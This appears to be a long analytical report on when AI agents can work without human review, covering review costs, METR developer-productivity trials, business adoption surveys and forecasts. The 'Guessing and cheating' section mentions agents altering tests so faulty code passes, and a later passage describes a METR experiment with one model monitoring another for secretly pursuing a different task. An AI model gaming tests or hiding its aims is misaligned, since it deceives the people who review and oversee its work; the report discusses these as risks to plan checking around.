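Lisanne Bainbridge called her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" because automating a plant could make its problems with human operators worse. Designers automated the routine work and left operators to deal with whatever went wrong, but operators had learned how to do that by running the plant themselves. As Friedrichsen quotes her, automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone still doing the work.

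The half-hour limit on attention came from vigilance studies that the psychologist Mackworth published in 1950. Bainbridge found problems with two common remedies. An automatic alarm can detect faults, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has trusted it for months probably won't. Requiring operators to keep a log is meant to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

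*Why Software Automation Is Hard* describes programmers who look at an agent's solution, read its explanation, think it makes sense and submit it. A clerk who has to tick a box beside every refund may do much the same, so records can show that a person reviewed the work even when nobody checked it carefully.

If reviewers become less careful as errors become rarer, customers benefit less from a better agent. Suppose a clerk catches 80% of wrong refunds when one in ten is wrong, but only half of them when one in 100 is. The clerk misses 20 errors per 1,000 refunds in the first case and five in the second, so a 90% drop in the agent's mistakes reduces the errors that reach customers by only 75%. These catch rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how real ones change for office agents over months of use.

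Bainbridge argued that people develop the skills supervisors need only by using them and seeing the results, so classroom training won't preserve them. Friedrichsen suggests that some people may specialise in repairing AI's mistakes and keep their skills by continuing to do the work themselves. In the refund shop, checking and correcting 1,000 refunds takes 25 hours a week, and the total would rise to 32.5 hours if clerks processed 100 of them by hand to stay in practice.

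### What METR found among programmers

Programmers were early users of agents, so researchers have more measurements of their time than of other office workers'. The best-known come from a METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

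The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues identified the AI's unreliability as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without. The other likely causes included how well the developers already knew their projects and how much of that knowledge was undocumented. In terms of the break-even formula, the developers worked quickly by hand, and the AI was hard to instruct and often failed, so it had little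 chance of saving them time.

That result is now out of date, since the models in the trial date from early 2025. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

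METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

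Developers were at least partly right about where AI would save time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers withheld from the trial were mostly of that kind, the trial missed much of the benefit.

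In the second trial, some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken them. Timing each task makes sense when a person does one at a time, but for somebody who runs five agents, the better measure is how much good work they finish in a day.

Surveys avoid these problems but bring back the risk that people misjudge their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

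### The cost to colleagues

An agent can save its user time while making more work for everyone else. By May 2026, the analytics company Faros AI had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected from the teams' own systems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that individual developers in this dataset were still getting more done, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

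These growth rates don't show that the teams were worse off overall, because review may have started as a small part of the job. If it doubles from two hours a week to four, a developer loses only 5% of a 40-hour week. The increase in incidents is more worrying, since it suggests reviewers were missing more despite spending longer looking. The figures don't separate the effects of AI from other changes in how the teams worked.

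More code also creates work outside the programming team. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* mentions support staff who have to learn each new feature, product managers who keep track of them all, and users who report the bugs. In other offices, the equivalent might be a ten-page report that its author produces in five minutes and six colleagues each spend half an hour reading. An employer should therefore count the time an agent's work takes from everyone, including people who never chose to use it, because asking only the agent's users could greatly understate the total.

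### Guessing and cheating

How closely people need to check an agent depends partly on whether it guesses or asks a person when it doesn't know a fact.

Suppose two agents receive 1,000 customer questions each, and neither can answer 100 of them correctly. The first agent guesses at 60 of those 100, gets them wrong, and passes the other 40 to a person. The second guesses at five, gets them wrong, and passes on 95. At six minutes a question, staff spend five and a half hours more on the questions the second agent passes on, but the first leaves 55 more wrong answers for somebody to find among the right ones. Most employers would prefer the second agent, unless wrong answers hardly matter.

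The comparison assumes that both agents have the same amount of knowledge, but real models differ. A model that guesses often could still give fewer wrong answers in total if it has far more knowledge. An agent that can look things up also has less need to guess.

Cheating also makes checking harder. An agent might change a test so that its faulty program passes, and a reviewer who looks only at the test result will approve the program. To catch this, somebody also has to look at how the agent got the result.

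An agent that rarely cheats may still guess often. An employer using such an agent might trust automated tests of its code but look up every fact in its reports. Switching to another model could reverse those priorities, so the employer would have to reconsider what to check as well as test the new model.

### Ways to check less

The simplest way to save time is to check a random sample. If the refund shop checks 100 of its 1,000 weekly refunds, the work takes under two hours instead of nearly 17. But if 5% of refunds are wrong, the clerk finds about five errors and misses 45. Sampling works much better for finding a mistake that the agent keeps repeating. If the agent misreads one rule and gets 20 refunds a week wrong, a sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The shop can then correct the agent's instructions and look for the rest. Sampling is therefore a good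 way to monitor an agent whose individual mistakes cost little, but it does not reliably prevent expensive ones.

Alternatively, the agent can pass doubtful cases to a person, as Waymo's cars do. Suppose it marks 200 refunds as doubtful and these include 40 of the 50 errors. A clerk who checks only those 200 spends three hours and 20 minutes and catches 80% of the errors, whereas a random 200 would contain only about ten. The benefit depends on how well the refunds the agent marks match its actual errors. In the Princeton study, this match was improving for customer service but not for open-ended work. As with Bainbridge's point about alarms, the shop still needs to sample some of the unmarked refunds, or it won't know when the agent starts leaving more of its errors unmarked.

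A second AI model can read all of an agent's output without losing focus. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a different task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. An employer that upgrades its agents may therefore have to upgrade their monitors too.

False alarms limit how much an AI reviewer saves. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of wrong refunds but also flags 5% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, it flags 40 of them and about 48 correct ones, so nearly half the flags are real. If the agent improves until only five in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer flags four of them and about 50 correct ones. A clerk who finds that about 13 in every 14 flags are false may soon stop taking them seriously. The 80% catch rate may also be too high, because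 AI reviewers make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

These methods work best together. In the refund shop with 50 errors a week, a clerk could check the 88 refunds flagged by the AI reviewer and a random 50 of the others. Checking these and spending ten minutes correcting each of the 40 flagged errors takes about nine hours a week, compared with 25 hours to check and correct everything. About ten wrong refunds go out unnoticed. The shop still saves time overall if each of them causes less than about an hour and a half of extra work, which seems likely for a refund. A missed mistake in a contract or a tax return could easily cause more, so a law or tax firm would have better reason to keep paying people to read everything.

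## What deployment so far shows

About a quarter of American businesses used some kind of AI in autumn 2026, but the official figures don't separate AI agents from chatbots or show how many agents work without review. The most detailed study of agents in use found that most stopped for human input within ten steps, though its data come from 2025. AI companies use agents much more extensively, especially to write code, which is easy to test. Programmers elsewhere who adopted AI tools also wrote far more code, but released only modestly more software.

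### Businesses that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

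The longer trend is hard to read because the Bureau changed its question. It originally asked only whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. Joining the two series in one chart would make adoption appear to nearly double within weeks.

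The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census working paper in which 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. These firms accounted for 32% of employment, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it mainly helped people with their tasks.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Younger firms used AI more than older ones, as we would expect if established firms were slower to reorganise, but young firms also do different kinds of work. These surveys also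 don't distinguish between an executive using a chatbot to shorten an email and a company using agents to pay its invoices.

### Where the 85% and the 5% come from

In a Cisco survey of senior IT and security leaders at large companies, 85% were "experimenting with, piloting, or deploying" agents and 5% had moved them into "broad production", according to Enterprise DNA. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published the figures at a security conference in March 2026. Articles about agents often shorten them to 85% of firms testing agents and only 5% running them.

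By July, Ellison had dropped the word "broad" in *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (2026). This matters because a company with one refund agent serving real customers is running an agent but might not count as being in broad production. The 85% also includes companies already deploying agents, so it isn't a count of firms stuck at the testing stage. Ellison herself cites an early 2026 S&P Global finding that 31% of organisations had at least one agent in production.

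She also cites research by Anaconda and Forrester in which 88% of agent pilots failed to reach production. That is a share of pilots, not of firms. If each pilot has an independent 12% chance of success, a firm that tries three has a 32% chance of getting at least one into production, which is close to S&P's figure. Agents can therefore spread fairly widely even if most pilots fail.

| Stage | Best available figure | What it leaves unclear |
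|---|---|---|
| Trying agents | 85% of large companies (Cisco) | How many had gone beyond a trial |
| Running at least one in production | 31% of organisations (S&P Global) | How much work the agent does, and who checks it |
| Running agents broadly | 5% of large companies (Cisco) | What counts as broad |
| Running agents without review | No good survey figure | Nearly everything |

Cisco's 5% figure is reasonable evidence that few large companies had agents throughout the business in early 2026, but it does little to show that hardly anyone used them.

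### How much freedom builders gave their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) come closest to filling the last row. (This Pan is not the lead author of *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.) They surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems.

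Of the sixty respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. With so few answers, even a random sample would leave the true share for at most ten steps between about 56% and 80%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers found many respondents through Berkeley events and their own professional networks.

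Teams usually limited their agents deliberately. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own work. Only one let an agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks. Another team's agent investigated faults in live computer systems but could only write a report for an engineer. Just over half of the surveyed agents served a company's own employees, and interviewees said they started with internal users because mistakes did less harm and someone was there to notice them.

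Two-thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for an agent's answer, which supports the idea that short outages do little harm. Model upgrades were more troublesome. One team kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

Technical performance, which included reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, was the top priority for 38% of respondents. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. These respondents were builders, who deal with technical problems all day, while Cisco's respondents worked in IT and security and most often named security and governance as the barrier. Each group may have named the problem closest to its own job, so the 38% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that reliability limits the pace of deployment. Arachne Mag cites a broader Anthropic survey of 81,000 people, in which unreliability was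 the most common worry about AI.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. The teams they interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, whose time horizon was about an hour and a half. A year later, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours for the best public models. The 68% figure therefore shows how cautious builders were before coding agents improved sharply at the end of 2025. Some of those limits have probably loosened since, but no comparable study shows by how much.

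### The fastest adopters

AI companies use agents far more heavily than the firms in these surveys. Infobae (2026) reports, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of typing the code themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

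The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge is a poor measure of what the company gained. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. The filing gave a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive in three months, so either the two figures measure different things or extra code adds less and less value.

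METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for a better measure of the company's progress. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

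Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The central estimate is that the pace of progress doubled, but the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Even a doubling is far smaller than the many-fold increase in code. Research also needs computing power for experiments and people to decide which experiments to run.

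Easy testing, expert users and commercial interest could each explain why AI companies moved so fast, and comparing different work within one company helps to separate these explanations. Anthropic's staff are experts in both coding and research planning, and the company has at least as much to gain from better research as from more code. Yet Claude writes nearly all the code and leads only about a quarter of research and development. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw early signs that it might. Expertise and commercial interest can't easily explain the difference between coding and research, but ease of testing can, because code is much quicker to test than a research direction.

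Commercial interest still matters, because a company that sells an agent has good reason to try it everywhere and publicise the result. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated in this case. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company in that position may also have reasons to understate its progress.

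### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier who never adopted it. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
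|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The well-known comparison of 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the gap. The last column adds up the other three, including agents working alone, which add commits but can't publish releases. Without them, commits rose by about 145%. The figure for releases also covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Those developers may be more active than average, and commits rose by only 62% among the most active quarter of people using agents alongside their own work. The gap between 62% and 20% is still large.

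The gain shrinks at different stages for different tools. With code completion, it had already shrunk to 11% by the time developers submitted changes for review, and it barely fell after that. With agents working alongside the developer, it fell from 65% at submission to 20% for releases. Between those stages, colleagues review the changes and somebody decides whether to publish them, so the drop is consistent with the idea that checking holds up the extra code. But the study didn't time the reviews, and a team that publishes once a month could also put twice as much into each release without releasing more often.

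Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort later on. If the output of one stage is multiplied by x and human effort stays the same, the standard formula multiplies the output of the next stage by

(0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

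where 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output. However large x becomes, the result never exceeds 1.59. Files changed count as another stage, so the formula applies five times between lines of code and releases. By then, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%.

Agents working alongside developers raised output by 20%. The model built by Demirer and colleagues limits the gain from help with writing code to 10%, so on this model the agents must be doing more than that. Demirer and colleagues agree that agents have begun to take over later stages of development, and expect the gap between coding gains and output gains to narrow as agents take over more. The 10% limit is only a rough guide, because they fitted the model to code completion alone and call it highly stylised.

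Slow reorganisation explains less of the gap. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. If people had mainly needed time to change how they worked, the gain should have grown gradually. Software releases did grow gradually, so reorganisation may still play some part at the end of the process. The data also cover mostly public projects, and reorganisation probably matters more inside large companies.

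Weak demand better explains what happened after release. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly in Google Play, but barely changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may be slow to discover new ones. Neither possibility explains much about why code went unreleased, except that developers who expect no users may never finish.

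Human work after the code is written, including review, therefore seems the best explanation for the gap between commits and releases. The data on individual developers end in December 2025, so they miss nearly all of the past year's improvement.

### Klarna pulls back and Salesforce expands

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again so that customers could always reach a person.

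Klarna kept its AI assistant, and by November 2025 put its output at the equivalent of 853 staff. The company had given up on replacing people completely but was still giving the agent more work, so this was not simply a failed deployment. Klarna's original figures measured how many conversations the assistant handled and gave little warning of the drop in quality.

Salesforce, which sells business software, went further. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Agents were by then handling about half of its customer conversations. Salesforce sells the same kind of agent to other companies, so it had a reason to publicise these figures. Neither company published error rates that would show whether unreliable answers or customers' preference for talking to a person limited its use of agents.

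### Cost of error and ease of checking

The amount of freedom agents have varies with the work, as these examples show.

| Work | Cost of an unnoticed error | Ease of checking | What agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Usually low before release, sometimes high after it | Easy where automatic tests exist | Write most of the code at Anthropic, while engineers direct and review |
| Customer support | Usually low per case | Moderate, since some customers complain | Finish many conversations alone and pass on the others |
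| Maintaining computer systems | High | Moderate | Find faults and suggest repairs, which engineers carry out |
| Insurance approval for medical care | High | Slow, because a mistake may appear only as a loss or a delay | Prepare cases, with experts checking the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest |
| Choosing directions for AI research | High | Slow | Assist researchers, who still make the most important decisions |

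People use AI even where errors can be serious. Health care and social assistance businesses were slightly more likely to use it than American businesses overall, at 27.6% against 24.6%, and finance was among the most common fields for the agents that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed. But people let agents do less alone when errors could be more serious. The insurance team is a partial exception, because it accepts some of its agent's most confident work without reading it, even though mistakes can be serious.

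Assisted use has spread first, and agents have the most freedom where mistakes do little harm or tests can catch them. This pattern supports the view that reliability limits the pace of deployment, at least for unattended work. The sudden improvement in coding when a better model appeared supports the rival view that errors can fall quickly enough to change how people work within months. There is less direct evidence that reorganisation sets the pace, apart from the higher use of AI at younger firms.

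However, the evidence is harder to interpret because work that software can check is also easier to train models on, so agents tend to be more capable at it. Five kinds of work are too few to separate the effect of easy checking from that of greater capability. Repeating the 2025 survey of agent builders would help. If builders now let agents run for hundreds of steps, unreliable models were probably what held them back. If most still stop an agent after ten steps, even though the models make far fewer mistakes, liability, security rules and old procedures would be more likely explanations.

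## Forecasting adoption from error rates and overhead

If benchmark trends continue, AI agents could do eight-hour software tasks with 99% success during 2028. Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, which moves the date to about 2029 or 2030, and employers will also need time to test agents and reorganise. The forecast below estimates when agents can work unattended, meaning that a well-prepared employer can stop reading every result. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate the date.

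### From the cost of a mistake to a date

The forecast has five steps:

1. Work out how often an agent can fail before reading all its work pays for itself.
2. Estimate the longest tasks that agents complete at that success rate today.
3. Shorten that length to allow for real work being harder than benchmarks.
4. Count the doublings still needed and multiply by the time each one takes.
5. Add time for testing and reorganisation.

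Step 1 rearranges the earlier calculation of when to stop reviewing:

acceptable failure rate = review time ÷ (share of failures caught × extra cost of a missed failure)

Suppose an eight-hour programming task takes 40 minutes to review, the reviewer catches 80% of failures, and a missed failure takes 80 more hours of work than a caught one. The acceptable failure rate is 40 minutes ÷ (0.8 × 4,800 minutes), or about 1%, so the agent must succeed about 99% of the time.

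Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(task length × discount ÷ horizon today)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon has to double. The best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, which implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes with Ord's formula or 8 minutes with METR's. An eight-hour task is 21 times as long as the first estimate or 60 times as long as the second, so the 99% horizon has to double 4.4 or 5.9 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 16 months (until March 2028) or 21 months (until August 2028).

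Those dates don't account for the real-work discount. Naam's comparison put benchmark horizons at 33 times those for OpenAI's internal work. Closing a gap of that size takes another five doublings, or 18 months, which moves the dates to between September 2029 and March 2030.

| Change to one assumption | Effect on the eight-hour date |
|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 7 months, as it did from 2019 to 2025 | About three years later |
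| The job needs 99.9% success | 12 to 14 months later |
| The real-work gap is three times as large | 6 months later |
| The real-work gap is 13-fold, the low end of the range based on METR's own results | 5 months earlier |
| The human times behind the horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 4 months earlier or later |

Errors in today's horizon affect the forecast date far less than the pace of improvement does, because a steady trend makes up a threefold error in half a year. The ErnestScribbler reanalysis found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date forward by two months at most.

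### Reasons to doubt the dates

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, so the starting point comes from a curve fitted mainly to much lower success rates. The 80% horizon seemed to be falling behind the 50% horizon in early 2026, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that it reached three hours in April and considers it on track to reach six by the end of the year. That would be a little over a fifth of the 50% horizon, about the same ratio as in 2025.

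The doublings may not be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty, and the estimated 99% horizons lie in that range. An agent that becomes dependable on five-minute tasks might therefore soon become dependable on half-hour ones, but take longer to reach eight hours. The newest horizons are also less certain than their precision suggests, because most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

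The discount is the least certain number in the calculation. Naam's 33-fold gap is for 80% success, and the gap at 99% could be much wider. OpenAI's agents complete 80% of internal tasks lasting 12 to 16 minutes, depending on the adjustment, and 46% of those lasting about three hours. Fitting METR's formula to those two points gives a 99% horizon of three to six seconds and moves the eight-hour date to the second half of 2030. That horizon is implausibly short for office work, so many of the failures on short tasks probably come from unclear requests, which longer horizons won't fix.

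The gap between benchmarks and real work may also be growing. Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. On METR's trend, benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and so grow about 2.6-fold in five months. If the gap with that trend had tripled, agents would have made no progress on real work, yet OpenAI said in September that its agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks. Part of the increase may come from comparing real work with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which horizons grow ever faster. A reader who expects the gap to keep growing can use the seven-month doubling time, under which agents improve about half as fast on real work as on benchmarks.

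Work done through a screen has a similar gap. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that METR's time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline ones but grew about as fast. An agent that has to click through old accounting software may therefore lag well behind one that can use the same software through code.

Finally, the calculation counts people's time but not computing, which can make an agent too expensive to use even if it is dependable enough for the job. Leaving out computing is reasonable for a refund, but Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At $150 an hour, that would pay for more than 150 hours of human work.

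### Three jobs

The model gives very different dates for software repairs, refunds and tax advice. In these invented cases, a reviewer always catches 80% of failures.

- A software repair takes a person four hours and 20 minutes to review. A missed failure costs ten hours more than a caught one, so about 4% of finished repairs can be wrong. Automatic tests catch nine in ten failures, and the agent tries again after each one.
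- A refund takes six minutes and one minute to review. A missed failure costs two hours more, so the agent needs 99% success.
- A piece of tax advice for a company takes three hours and 30 minutes to review. A missed failure costs the equivalent of 600 hours more in penalties and claims, or $90,000 at $150 an hour, so the agent needs 99.9% success.

The tests lower the success rate the software agent needs on a single attempt to just 70%, provided that retries work as well as first attempts. If the agent succeeds on 70 of 100 attempts, the tests catch 27 of the 30 failures and miss three. Of the 73 attempts that pass, only those three, or about 4%, are wrong.

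| | Software repair | Refund | Tax advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed | 70% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Estimated horizon at that rate today | 10 to 14 hours | 8 to 23 minutes | 32 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Ready, on benchmark trends | Already | Already | October 2028 to May 2029 |
| Ready, with the 33-fold discount | End of 2027 | October 2027 to April 2028 | April to December 2030 |
| Ready, with the discount and a 7-month doubling time | Around the end of 2028 | September 2028 to August 2029 | Mid-2033 to September 2034 |

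For software, a company has the most control over its tests. Without them, the agent would need 96% success, which delays the discounted date by about a year. The slower doubling time also adds about a year. A company that wants unattended agents sooner may therefore gain more from writing better tests than from waiting for a better model.

The forecast date for refunds depends mostly on whether the discount applies. The discount comes from research at an AI company, where a request may be vague and the method unknown. Refunds are short and follow written rules. Klarna and Salesforce already let agents finish many customer conversations alone, but a company can tolerate mistakes in answers to simple questions that it wouldn't accept in payments.

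For tax advice, the choice of doubling time changes the forecast date by more than three years. The longer doubling time may well be more accurate, because Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

TaxBench allows a more direct estimate for tax. GPT-5.5 Pro got 78% of its real tasks right, so its failure rate would have to fall from 22% to 0.1%. If errors fall as the horizon formulas predict, that would take about two and a half years at the fast pace and about five at the slow one. Counting from mid-2026, an agent would be ready around 2029 or 2031. This estimate omits the discount because the tasks were real, but it assumes that they are as hard as the advice a particular firm gives.

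### Adding time for testing and reorganisation

An employer also has to show that the agent meets its standard. The refund shop handles 1,000 refunds a week, so it can collect the 300 error-free cases it needs in about two days. A tax firm needs about 3,000 error-free cases for its stricter standard. If it gives 1,000 pieces of advice a year, collecting that many takes three years and 1,500 hours of review. By then its supplier will probably have replaced the model several times, and the firm would have to start again.

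A single tax firm therefore can't realistically prove that its agent is good enough. A supplier could pool results from hundreds of firms, but the firms' clients and working methods differ, and a firm's insurer would have to accept the evidence. This could delay unattended tax advice until years after agents become capable of it.

The allowances below are guesses. A software team that already uses agents might need 3 to 12 months to improve its tests and stop routine reviews. A refund desk might need 6 to 18 months to set limits, connect its records and agree on who pays for mistakes, and a tax firm might need 2 to 5 years. Adding these allowances to the discounted dates gives 2028 to early 2030 for software repairs, 2028 to early 2031 for refunds and 2032 to 2039 for tax advice.

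Adding the whole allowance for preparation assumes that employers start preparing only once an agent is good enough, but many will start earlier. A shop can write down its refund rules now, while a clerk still checks every payment. If employers finish all their preparation before the agent is good enough, agents could give tax advice unattended as early as 2030. An employer that starts late would still face the full delay, even if the agent had been ready for years.

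### How quickly machine tools and robots spread

These dates are for well-prepared employers, and the rest may follow much later. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions instead of a worker's hand movements, spread slowly. MIT demonstrated one in 1952, but in 1983 the trade magazine *American Machinist* counted only about 103,000 in the United States, roughly 5% of the country's machine tools. That share understates their importance, because one controlled machine could do the work of several ordinary ones. It was also low partly because old machines lasted a long time, and factories had little reason to scrap a lathe that still worked.

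Industrial robots spread quickly at first and then more slowly. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that factories worldwide had 3,000 robots in 1973, 66,000 in 1983, 800,000 in 2003 and about 4.66 million in 2024. The number doubled about every 2.2 years from 1973 to 1983, every 5.6 years from 1983 to 2003 and every eight years from 2003 to 2024. Even so, there were only 162 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2023. South Korea had more than 1,000 and the United States had 295.

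Robots spread slowly partly because they were unreliable, but factories also had to buy the machines, find technicians and wait for old equipment to wear out, and many products didn't suit robots. Rented software avoids most of these obstacles. A small firm can try an agent on one task for a few dollars, whereas a firm that buys a robot cell risks losing a large investment if it doesn't work. Agents should therefore spread much faster than robots did, though companies still have to build the computing capacity to run them.

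Business surveys support a faster pace of adoption, but one still slower than the growth in capability. In Census Bureau figures, the share of American businesses using AI doubled about every 18 months between 2023 and late 2025, and has since grown at a rate that would double it in about 22 months. Over 22 months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 70-fold. These surveys measure only whether a firm uses AI, so they miss increased use at firms that already use it.

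That pace gives a rough estimate of when agents will be common. In Cisco's survey, 5% of large companies had agents in broad production in early 2026. If that share doubles every 18 to 22 months, it will reach half in 2031 or 2032. Growth usually slows as fewer firms remain to adopt, which would make the date later. But agents may spread faster than AI in general has, because they can take over whole tasks.

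### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Some forecasters expect AI to become capable much sooner than the model suggests. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

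If they are right, the discount and the doubling time no longer matter, because an agent would be good enough for all three jobs by the end of 2027. That leaves only the allowance for testing and reorganisation, which puts unattended tax advice between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032. Even this forecast doesn't imply that offices will be automated in 2028. AI that can do all office work might also shorten the allowance, for example by writing the tests and redesigning the procedures, but it can't make decisions for an insurer or a regulator.

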